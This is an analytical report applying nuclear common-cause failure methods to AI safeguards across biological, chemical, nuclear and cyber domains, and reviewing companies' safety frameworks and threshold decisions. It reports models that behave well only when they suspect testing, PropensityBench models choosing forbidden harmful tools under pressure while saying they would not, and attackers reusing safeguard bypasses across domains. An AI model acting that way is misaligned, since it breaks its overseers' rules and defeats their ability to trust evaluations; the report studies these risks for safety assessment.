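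Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) write in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that a common-cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that connects the components to it. If two backup generators stop because of dirty fuel, the fuel is the cause and their shared tank is the coupling. Separate tanks would help, unless the same delivery filled both. For AI safeguards, the cause might be a gap in refusal training, and the coupling is the use of one model for every subject.

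The beta-factor method divides a component's failures into those with a shared cause and those without. If each of two safeguards fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of that probability comes from a cause that disables both, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and β, the share of those failures that come from a shared cause, is 0.2. The shared cause disables both 2% of the time. Each also fails on its own 8% of the time, so both fail by coincidence 0.64% of the time. In total, both fail about 2.6% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent.

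More safeguards don't help much if they all have the same shared cause:

| Safeguards that must all fail | Independent | β = 0.02 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.16% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.29% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 2.00% |

With a β of 0.2, the chance of total failure can't go below 2% however many safeguards a company adds. Two safeguards with a β of 0.02 protect better than four with a β of 0.2. A company with the higher β would gain more from finding and removing the shared cause than from adding another safeguard of the same kind. For example, it could have a separate team build one safeguard on a different model.

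The method also works for one safeguard across several domains. If refusal training fails 10% of the time in each of four domains and β is 0.2, it fails in all four about 2% of the time, compared with 0.01% under independence. The chance that it fails in at least one domain is about 30%, compared with 34% under independence.

A β of 0.2 is pessimistic by nuclear standards. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses values from 0.02 to a worst case of 0.2 for reactor components within one system, and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for failures across a whole plant. Engineers can also estimate β with a scoring sheet, such as the one in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022). They grade a system in eight categories and add up the points. The resulting β ranges from 0.001, for the best grade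 in every category, to 0.3, for the worst.

Nobody appears to have measured β for AI safeguards, and it could be higher than any of these values. Valves and generators mostly fail by accident, but attackers look for weaknesses and may try what worked in one domain in the others. They can also share their methods, which can make a rare failure common until the company fixes it. Wisakanto and colleagues add that the AI system may find and exploit failure modes that nobody anticipated, so its failure rate can change over time. They argue that a wrong assumption about safeguards may invalidate the whole safety assessment. If a company wrongly assumed that its refusal training was sound in all four domains, all four assessments could be invalid.

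The method can overstate the chance of total failure because its main simplification is that a shared cause disables everything. A weakness in refusal training might work in biology and chemistry but not in cyber operations. Reactor analysts now often use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, with separate probabilities for two, three or more components in a group failing together. In the US figures for a group of four emergency generators, about 0.7% of failure events involve two generators failing together, 0.5% involve three and 0.15% involve all four.

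### Several reactors on one site

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled most of its backup power. Three reactors melted down. Assessing each reactor separately can give a good estimate for each and still miss a disaster in which several fail together. Separate assessments of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risk might similarly miss a failure that affects all four domains.

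Even so, failures across reactors seem fairly rare. In *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found ten in which similar equipment had failed at two reactors on one site at about the same time. Every component in the group failed in only three of those ten.

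The NRC concluded that failures are usually less strongly linked between reactors than between components in one system. Some of its risk models had treated the two links as equally strong, and in some assessments this assumption contributed more to the estimated risk than anything else. Until it has better data, the NRC recommends multiplying the usual common-cause figures by 0.1 when the equipment belongs to different reactors. For a site where two reactors share four emergency generators, that lowers the chance of losing all four from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million. So analysts can overstate dependence too, and an AI company shouldn't assume that a failure in one domain means failure in all.

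Six of the ten cases involved strainers, which filter the water a plant takes in for cooling. Ice or marine life can clog the strainers of every reactor that draws on the same water. The NRC thinks that in events like these, failures could be as strongly correlated between reactors as within one.

The four hazard domains at an AI company all depend on one model, one account system and one set of weights. This makes them look more like the strainers than the generators, since two reactors have separate generators even if the same factory made them. A discount of 0.1 would be hard to justify for any of these shared parts. It might suit the barriers outside the company better, because a DNA company's screening and a software owner's patches have little in common.

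Equipment of different types can also fail together. The NRC describes a 1998 case in which motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one plant both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The plant had two kinds of pump partly so that one problem wouldn't disable both. Similarly, if an AI company uses one model to monitor another and builds both from the same base model, both could fail for the same reason.

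The NRC's count is probably too low. Its database records failures by reactor, so the staff had to infer the links from the dates, and they could not spot cases where only one component failed at each reactor. An AI company that files its incidents by domain would have the same trouble finding a shared cause.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. A reactor designer can put a wall between two generators, but there is no obvious way to separate a neural network's knowledge of chemistry from its knowledge of software. The paper also argues that the opacity of current AI systems is an obstacle to strong guarantees.

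### Errors that affect every test

A company usually uses tests to decide how strong its safeguards need to be, so an error that affects all of its tests could leave its safeguards too weak in every domain. There is evidence from 2025 or 2026 for three possible causes of such an error.

Weak elicitation, meaning testers don't get the best performance a model is capable of, is one reason tests can fail in several domains at once. Better software around the model raised one score on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

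Too small a compute budget can have the same effect, since performance in the institute's 2026 cyber tests was still improving at the token limit. A low limit probably matters most for long tasks, such as an attack with dozens of steps, and least for multiple-choice questions. A company that set a low limit in every domain to save money might therefore get a fair result on chemistry knowledge and a badly misleading one on cyber operations.

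A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes this as increasingly common. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could look safe in every domain, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same fault can lower scores by quite different amounts on different tests. For example, poor elicitation might reduce a model's effective capability from 150 to 145. Under Epoch AI's formula for predicting scores, with a slope of 0.2, the model's score on a chemistry test with a difficulty of 145 would drop from 73% to 50%. On an easier biology test, with a difficulty of 130, it would drop from 98% to 95%. The chemistry team might notice that something was wrong when the biology team did not.

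Averaging the results across domains may not reduce the error. If the errors in four domains are independent and each is typically about 10 points, the average is off by about 5 points. If one fault causes all four errors, the average is still off by about 10. The beta-factor table also applies to tests. When each of four tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability and β is 0.2, all four miss it about 2% of the time.

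Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A company could catch some errors that affect several domains by having an outside group with its own software and a larger budget repeat the tests in one domain. If the outside group got much higher scores, the company would have reason to distrust its own results in the other three.

### PropensityBench

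*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any link between how capable a model is and how well it follows safety rules, so greater ability may not bring better protection.

In one study, 12 models worked on simulated jobs in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (attempts by an AI system to copy itself, gain resources or escape control). Each model had a safe tool and a harmful tool for each job, and a clear warning against the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. The model then got up to twelve messages of growing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a larger financial loss. A model's propensity score is the share of these scenarios in which it used the harmful tool. Scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

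Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The correlation was about 0.10. They conclude that general capability and safety are largely unrelated, and that developers have to work on safety as a separate goal.

The correlation of 0.10 is based on only 12 models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so there could be a moderately strong relationship in either direction. The sign is also unclear, because the text gives 0.10 as the correlation of capability with safety, while a chart caption seems to give it as the correlation of capability with harmful choices. The result still counts against the hope that capable models will be safe automatically, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest capability ratings and the worst propensity score.

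Safety failures in different domains are related. Across the same 12 models, the propensity scores in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity correlate at between 0.92 and 0.98. A model that often chose the harmful tool in one of these domains nearly always did so in the other two. The average rates do differ, from 34.1% in biology to 55.5% in cybersecurity, and Sehwag and colleagues call the weaknesses "highly domain-specific." But the models rank in much the same order in each domain, which suggests that safe behavior has a common cause separate from general capability. Part of the correlation may come from the test itself, which used the same format and types of pressure throughout.

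If capability and safety really are unrelated, a rise in general research ability will neither weaken nor strengthen a model's safety training, so the model could give more help in every domain with no better protection in any. If a developer's safety training is poor, it will probably be poor in several domains at once.

PropensityBench measures what a model does under pressure to finish its own task. It doesn't measure whether the model would help a person who wanted to cause harm, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The benchmark also has no nuclear scenarios, and the newest models tested date from 2025.

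It does provide one of the clearest measurements of a shared testing error. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the scenarios with neutral names for the harmful tools, but kept the same functions and the same warnings. The average propensity score rose in every domain:

| Domain | Names that signaled harm | Neutral names | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 34.1% | 52.2% | 18.1 |
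| Chemistry | 43.5% | 63.2% | 19.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 55.5% | 70.0% | 14.5 |

An evaluator who used only the alarming names would have underestimated the problem by 15 to 20 points in all three domains. Asking the models about the rules would have been even more misleading. They answered more than 99% of the time that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool, so nearly all of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have passed.

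## Does crossing a threshold in one domain warn of the others?

When a model crosses the threshold in one domain, that is a warning about the others if a rise in general research ability caused it. If the developer instead trained the model heavily in that one domain, the model may be no closer to the other thresholds than before. The dates companies announce for these crossings rarely show which of these happened, and safety teams often have to start building safeguards before they can find out.

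### Crossing dates

We can write an AI model's ability in a domain as

ability = s + w × G + x

G is general ability, which is the same number in every domain. The starting level s is the ability the model would have if G were zero, the weight w is how strongly general ability counts in this domain, and x is whatever training aimed at the domain has added. If G is G₀ today and rises by r points a year, ability reaches a threshold T after

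t = (T − s − x − w × G₀) ÷ (w × r) years

Suppose that w is 1 in every domain, that nobody does domain-specific training, and that r is 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the cyber threshold is 5 points further away than the biology one, models cross it four months later. At twice the pace, the gap is two months. At the original pace but with w at 0.5 in both domains, the gap is eight months.

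Capability rises in steps as new models are released, so a model can also cross two thresholds at once. A company that releases a model every six months adds 7.5 points each time, and there is a one-in-three chance that a single release crosses two thresholds 5 points apart.

Domain-specific training can reverse the order in which the biology and cyber thresholds are crossed. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, which equals 8.75 points at 15 points a year. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether all of that lead came from cyber training. If it did, x is 8.75 and the cyber crossing moves from four months after the biology one to three months before it. Epoch AI's interval for the lead runs from 3 to 13 months. With a 3-month lead, cyber would still come second, while with a 13-month lead it would come first by nine months.

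A model's abilities can also jump late in its development. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. A safety team that relied on tests of the early checkpoint would have missed most of the jump.

The order is hard to predict even without jumps, because nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. If the errors in their estimated positions are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of about 5 points, there is a 24% chance that the threshold expected second comes first. The weights are also uncertain, and the Epoch AI domain indexes can't supply them because Epoch AI rescales every index to rise at the general pace.

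### OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company has published enough decisions to compare with the formula, though only for some domains.

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High for the first time | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High for the first time |
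| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical for the first time |
| 30 October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High | Critical |

Biology and chemistry reached High 203 days before cyber did. At 15 points a year, that would put the two High thresholds about 8 points apart. Cyber was nevertheless the first to reach Critical, 208 days after it reached High, while biology and chemistry stayed at High. On 5 November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

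A model crossed the cyber threshold within seven months of the biology decision of July 2025. That timing does not by itself show that the first crossing warned of the second, because when all abilities are improving, a prediction that the next threshold will be crossed eventually comes true whether or not the two are related. OpenAI based its warning on the trend in cyber ability. In November 2025, it kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the cyber threshold "in the near future." It repeated the forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the next model in the series crossed the threshold.

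Astra is a better test case because OpenAI published biology and cyber operations scores for both it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two outside groups, the security firm Irregular and the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio, ran four of the five tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
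| Cyber: working out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Biology: rebuilding AI tools from published papers | 69% | 83% |
| Biology: practical knowledge of human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology: rare expert knowledge | 67.6% | 59.2% |

The last Astra figure was originally 61.6%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected it in October because Astra, unlike the other models, had been able to search the web.

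Astra improved a lot at cyber operations and at the biology task that is mostly programming, but not on these two tests of biological knowledge. The overlap explanation, in which domains share many small skills, predicts roughly this pattern. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, which differ in more than their cyber training, and Astra also got the best score SecureBio had seen on a virology test. If the pattern holds, crossing a cyber threshold is a warning about the parts of biology that people do on a computer, and much less of a warning about the rest.

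### What the dates measure

None of these dates marks when an ability appeared. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. On another set, about laboratory procedures, it had the best score of any model but still fell short of the median expert. OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution, because earlier models had been close to the threshold and a series of small gains could add up to cross it.

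The cyber decision was precautionary too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests, and that passing them was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model scored about the same as its predecessor on two of the tests (90% against 87% on one of them), and its biology scores had barely changed. The cyber rating therefore changed in February because a model passed the last remaining test, with no sign of a sudden general improvement at that point.

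Precaution alone can create a gap between announcement dates. Suppose a company raises a rating as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, and its estimates could be off by 10 points in biology but only 5 in cyber operations. It will then raise the biology rating eight months before its best estimate reaches the threshold, and the cyber rating four months before. Even if the two abilities cross on the same day, the announcements will come four months apart.

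The thresholds are also defined differently across domains. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for a novice, while in cyber operations it concerns automation, such as attacking reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish. Because these are different kinds of capability, there is no reason to expect the two thresholds to be a fixed number of points apart on one scale.

The tests also change. OpenAI reports that models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the cyber challenges it introduced with ChatGPT agent than on the old ones. For Critical biology, it now has a test that involves predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Astra's error score was 13.13 against a cutoff of 9.40 (lower is better), but OpenAI calls the cutoff preliminary and set it partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The definitions may change next, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules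 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can even depend on how refusals are scored. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, just under OpenAI's 80% mark for High. But a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, so OpenAI also counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 85.0%.

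The chemistry dates add almost no information to the biology ones. OpenAI rates the two together and relies on biology tests for both, because biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic also has joint chemical and biological levels, CB-1 and CB-2. If a company raises a joint rating because of biology, chemistry appears to cross the threshold on the same day, even if nobody has tested it.

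Nuclear technology can't be included in this comparison. None of OpenAI's decisions concerns a nuclear threshold, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) groups nuclear threats with chemical, biological and radiological ones in a single level, which a model could reach through biology alone. In the formula, the nuclear starting level, weight and threshold are all unknown.

### Updating after a surprise

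What should an assessor do when one domain turns out to be more dangerous than expected? In the earlier four-domain example, there was a 10% chance that the model's ability was high. The yearly risk in each domain was 9.1% if it was and 0.1% if it wasn't, for an average of 1%.

Suppose a biological catastrophe happens and it's clear that the model helped. By Bayes' rule,

P(high ability, given the catastrophe) = (0.1 × 9.1%) ÷ 1% = 91%

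The risk in chemistry is then

0.91 × 9.1% + 0.09 × 0.1% = 8.3%

One event has raised the estimates for chemical, nuclear and cyber catastrophes from 1% to about 8.3% each. A year without a catastrophe in any domain is much weaker evidence and lowers each estimate only from 1% to 0.74%.

The calculation assumes that ability affects every domain equally. If nuclear risk depends on access to controlled material and hardly at all on research ability, a biological catastrophe is no reason to change the nuclear estimate.

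A threshold crossing is weaker evidence of high general ability than a catastrophe, which in this example is 91 times as likely if ability is high as if it isn't. An unexpectedly early crossing in cyber operations might have a 60% chance if ability is high and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing one would then raise the chance of high ability from 10% to 25%, and the estimated risk in each of the other domains from 1% to 2.35%. If the developer had just finished a big round of cyber training, the crossing might be equally likely whether or not ability is high, and the other estimates should stay at 1%.

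The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose that a model scores 8.75 points higher in cyber operations than its developer forecast, and that past surprises have come equally from general ability and from the domain itself. The best guess is that half of this one is general. Thresholds in the other domains are then about 4.4 points closer, so the developer should expect to reach them three and a half months sooner. If domain-specific surprises are typically twice as large as general ones, only a fifth of the surprise carries over, and the dates move by about six weeks. (The shares depend on the squares of the typical sizes.)

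Often, though, a developer can measure general ability (G) with ordinary benchmarks instead of inferring it from a crossing. Google already uses such benchmarks, along with a model's size and other characteristics, to help decide whether a new version needs another full assessment. A developer that knows G learns little about biology when a model crosses the cyber threshold. A rise in G is a better and earlier warning, since it can appear before the model reaches the threshold in any domain.

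Crossing a threshold in one domain can still be informative if it reveals a fault shared by all the tests. The biology and chemistry results are then worth rechecking, even if the benchmarks show no rise in general ability.

### Three safeguards, six months each

Early warning matters because safeguards take time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says one reason to set thresholds in advance is that CBRN and advanced cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time to address.

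Suppose a developer's models cross thresholds in three domains, at months 0, 2 and 4, and each domain needs a safeguard that takes one team six months to build. The developer starts no work on safeguards until the first crossing. The table shows how long each domain goes without its safeguard.

| Plan | Safeguards ready at month | Months unprotected in each domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team builds them in turn | 6, 12, 18 | 6, 10, 14 | 30 |
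| Three teams, each starting when its own domain crosses | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 6, 6 | 18 |
| Three teams, all starting at the first crossing | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 |
| One team divides its time equally among all three | 18, 18, 18 | 18, 16, 14 | 48 |

Building in parallel from the first crossing cuts the total from 30 months to 12. Of the 18 months saved, 12 come from having three teams and only six from treating the first crossing as a warning about the other two. Without the extra people, parallel work is the worst plan in the table, because nothing is finished until month 18. People who understand both AI and biological weapons are hard to hire at short notice.

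Every plan leaves the first domain unprotected for at least six months. To avoid a gap, three teams would have to start six months before the first crossing, when general ability is 7.5 points below that threshold. A single team would have to start 14 months before, at 17.5 points below, to finish the three safeguards by months −8, −2 and 4, counted from the first crossing.

Google's alert thresholds are a way to get such a head start. An alert should go off when a model might reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. If safeguards take six months and assessments happen every three months, an alert needs a margin of about 11 points at the current pace. A domain-specific jump of 8.75 points would use up most of that margin at once. Google plans to adjust its alerts or test more often if progress makes the margin too small. But it may choose the specific safeguards only when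 a model reaches the critical level, after much of the lead time has passed.

The example is too pessimistic if the safeguards share parts, such as account checks and monitoring software, which serve every domain. If three of the six months go into shared parts, a single team working on one domain at a time finishes at months 6, 9 and 12, and the total falls from 30 months to 21. But shared parts can fail in every domain at once, so sharing them saves time and makes the safeguards somewhat less reliable.

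A developer can also delay a release to avoid exposing the public. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra and was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. The release began 27 days later, on 3 September. That's much less than six months, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, so it was building on existing ones. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

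Biology followed a similar course in 2025. OpenAI described its preparations in June, as its models approached the High rating, and applied that rating in July. Neither case shows how long it takes to build protections in a domain that nobody has prepared for.

If a developer withholds a model until every safeguard is ready, the gaps in the table become release delays. Given the threshold crossings above, a model that needed all three safeguards would be ready for release at month 6 under the best plan and month 18 under the first or last. Competitors might not wait, and withholding the model doesn't protect against theft or against harm from the model itself during development. For that reason, OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards inside the company.

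### Early protection and its costs

The simplest response to correlated ability is to apply safeguards in every domain as soon as one crosses its threshold. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports acting early within a single domain. Its *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, and calls this kind of precaution essential. Extending that precaution to other domains is a bigger step, because the evidence then comes from a different subject.

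Stricter limits on what a model will answer mostly affect people who are doing nothing wrong. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved life-science organizations, has the same weights as Astra but looser limits. On the test of biological risk knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Without credit for refusals, Astra got 63.3% right, 15 points less than GPT-Rosalind-6. That gap gives some idea of how much help scientists without approved access lose, although the test consists of sensitive questions that most scientists rarely ask.

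Cyber safeguards have similar drawbacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that when the company first applied High in February, it began sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model and expected this to affect very few requests. With Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Restricting access can also leave flaws unfixed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Linux, and only selected customers can use it to look for more.

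False alarms add up across domains. If four filters, one per domain, each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they flag 3.94% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and the filters catch 90% of those, then out of a million requests they flag 90 malicious ones and about 39,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests are harmless. The filters would flag fewer harmless requests in total if they tended to make the same errors.

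Whether early protection is justified depends on the chance that the second domain has already crossed its threshold. In the example with uncertain thresholds, that chance was 24% when the first domain crossed. Turning on ready safeguards right away is then worthwhile if the harm they would prevent in a domain that has crossed is more than about four times the burden on legitimate users. This condition is easy to meet for biology, where a single epidemic could kill millions. It is harder to meet for nuclear questions from the general public, since few of the people asking could act on the answers. A safety team should also retest the second domain as soon as it can, because a clear result would move the 24% estimate much closer to 0% or 100%.

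Under a stricter rule, OpenAI would have rated Astra Critical in biology merely because it was Critical in cyber, even though its biology results were below OpenAI's thresholds for Critical. OpenAI would then have had to meet a higher standard before giving the model to drug companies and laboratories. The thresholds are rough and may be misplaced, but in this case the cyber rating would probably have been a false alarm for biology.

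A developer could start building safeguards for every domain when general ability rises or a model crosses its first threshold in any domain, but tighten refusals in each domain only when that domain's own tests show the need. False alarms would then waste mostly the developer's staff time and computing, while researchers could carry on much as before. This plan requires tests good enough to show when to tighten refusals, and nuclear technology, which has no public series of scores, lacks them.

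## How do safety frameworks combine the domains, and what could they change?

The large AI companies set separate thresholds for each domain, and most of them also decide one domain at a time whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic has promised to assess the overall risk as well, but has not stated a method. Treating the domains separately is not necessarily a mistake, but it means a model can come close to several thresholds without crossing any. Such models should be fairly common if abilities in the domains rise together.

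### Separate thresholds and independence

A company can have separate thresholds without assuming anything about how the domains are related. Suppose it holds back any model that crosses a threshold until the safeguards for that domain are ready. This rule doesn't involve multiplying probabilities, so it doesn't require the domains to be independent. Independence is assumed only when somebody calculates a joint probability by multiplication, for example by squaring a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of two domains to get the chance of both.

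A different weakness of the rule is that it accounts for only the worst domain. For example, a hypothetical company might require safeguards in any domain where a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is above 1%.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Nuclear | Cyber | Sum | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | Yes, in biology |
| Model B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.6% | No |

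Model B needs no safeguards, although it would cause more than twice as many catastrophes on average as model A. If safeguards cut model A's biology risk by 90%, model B is between eight and nine times as dangerous. These figures are the same whether or not the domains are correlated. Correlated ability matters because it affects how often developers end up with a model like B.

Real thresholds mark levels of capability, not of risk. Model B can't exist if risk stays near zero up to the threshold and then jumps, but it is a realistic worry if risk rises gradually with capability. There have been too few uplift trials to show which pattern is closer to the truth.

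### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the four companies' current frameworks. Google and Meta both updated theirs in April 2026, Meta under the new title *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. All four frameworks also cover dangers outside the four hazard domains, such as AI systems that speed up AI research, but the table leaves these out.

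| | Hazard domains with thresholds | Nuclear | Overall judgment of risk | What prompts new tests | Protection that serves several domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry together; cyber | Under study, no threshold | Thresholds apply by category | Each move from research to internal use to release | Monitoring, isolated test environments |
| Anthropic | Chemistry and biology together | No threshold | Yes, every three to six months | A significantly more capable model | Security for the weights |
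| Google | CBRN; cyber | Part of CBRN | Acceptance goes level by level | A material gain in performance | One security level for CBRN and cyber |
| Meta | Chemistry and biology together; cyber | Under study, no threshold | One rating, set by the worst scenario | General skills, such as coding | Security for the weights |

Google is the only one of the four with a threshold that covers nuclear weapons. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in its Research Categories, which, unlike its Tracked Categories, have no thresholds. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Meta has no nuclear threshold because it considers access to materials the main obstacle to a weapon, and expert information a lesser one.

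Anthropic's safety policy used to cover nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes an earlier version with two thresholds that each covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher threshold concerned help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's current policy mentions only chemical and biological weapons, and its higher threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Leaving out nuclear technology makes sense for novices but less so for states, which are more likely to gain from nuclear uplift.

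Anthropic's current list has no cyber threshold either, even though Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in that domain. Anthropic can still discuss cyber risk in its regular Risk Reports, because the threats on the list are only the minimum those reports must cover.

### Thresholds for a common cause

None of the four companies has a threshold for general research ability itself. Google comes close by listing "scientific understanding" among the cross-cutting capabilities its assessments must evaluate, along with reasoning, tool use and the ability to act independently. But a model can't reach a critical level through scientific understanding alone.

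Companies do have thresholds for AI research. Anthropic explains that automating this work could speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly," which is a common-cause argument. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind models by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

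This threshold is very high. A model could give real help with failed experiments in several domains long before it could replace the whole research staff of an AI company. Anthropic's definition also includes energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could threaten international security. For now, the company tests only for AI research, because it expects models to be strongest there and finds that field easier to measure.

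The automated-research threshold protects against a future rise in risk across all the domains at once, but it isn't designed to catch a model that already gives moderate help in each of them.

### Who judges the whole?

Anthropic goes furthest toward a joint assessment. It promises that each Risk Report will include an estimate of the risk that remains from every threat after safeguards, an assessment of the overall risk, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it. The promise of an overall assessment is one sentence long and doesn't commit Anthropic to naming a measure, such as expected harm or the chance of at least one catastrophe, so Anthropic could fulfill it with either a calculation or a paragraph of opinion.

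Outside reviewers might not fill that gap. Anthropic asks them to comment on the quality of its reasoning and the overall level of risk, but its policy allows it to split a report among reviewers by expertise. Splitting the report is sensible for checking the biology, but it could mean that each reviewer sees one part and nobody outside the company sees all of it. Anthropic requires a full external review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

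Meta rates a model High if it could substantially contribute to any one scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome, and "moderate or lower" otherwise. Although Meta describes this rating as an aggregation of assessments across many threat scenarios, several moderate results don't add up to a High one. Meta also lists only outcomes that are catastrophic in themselves, so the framework has no obvious place for a combination of smaller harms in different domains.

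Google decides whether to accept the risk at each critical level separately, and it chooses safeguards to deal with "just" that level. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, so model B would pass. In April Google added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model like B might reach the one for CBRN, but there is none yet for cyber operations.

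These companies mostly use a general rise in ability as the signal to test again. Google checks for one after each round of later-stage training. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analyzed before. Meta picks tests to suit each model, so a model that gets good enough at coding will typically face cyber tests. General scores are less useful when a testing error has hidden a model's skills in an area such as biology, because the same error may have lowered its general scores too.

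In November 2026 OpenAI described a joint review of its safeguards, but not of the risks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage the company asks whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to. Much of the framework OpenAI is rewriting dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

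### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires companies that sign the code to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based at least partly on a model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Like Google's framework, the code puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one heading.

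The same measure also calls for companies to decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each individual risk, but it gives no formula for doing so. A company could satisfy it with a careful joint estimate, or it could reason that the whole must be acceptable because every part is, which is the mistake in the example of model B. Much depends on what the EU's AI Office will accept.

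California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers.

### What reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed review of these frameworks, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice among its competitors on every criterion.

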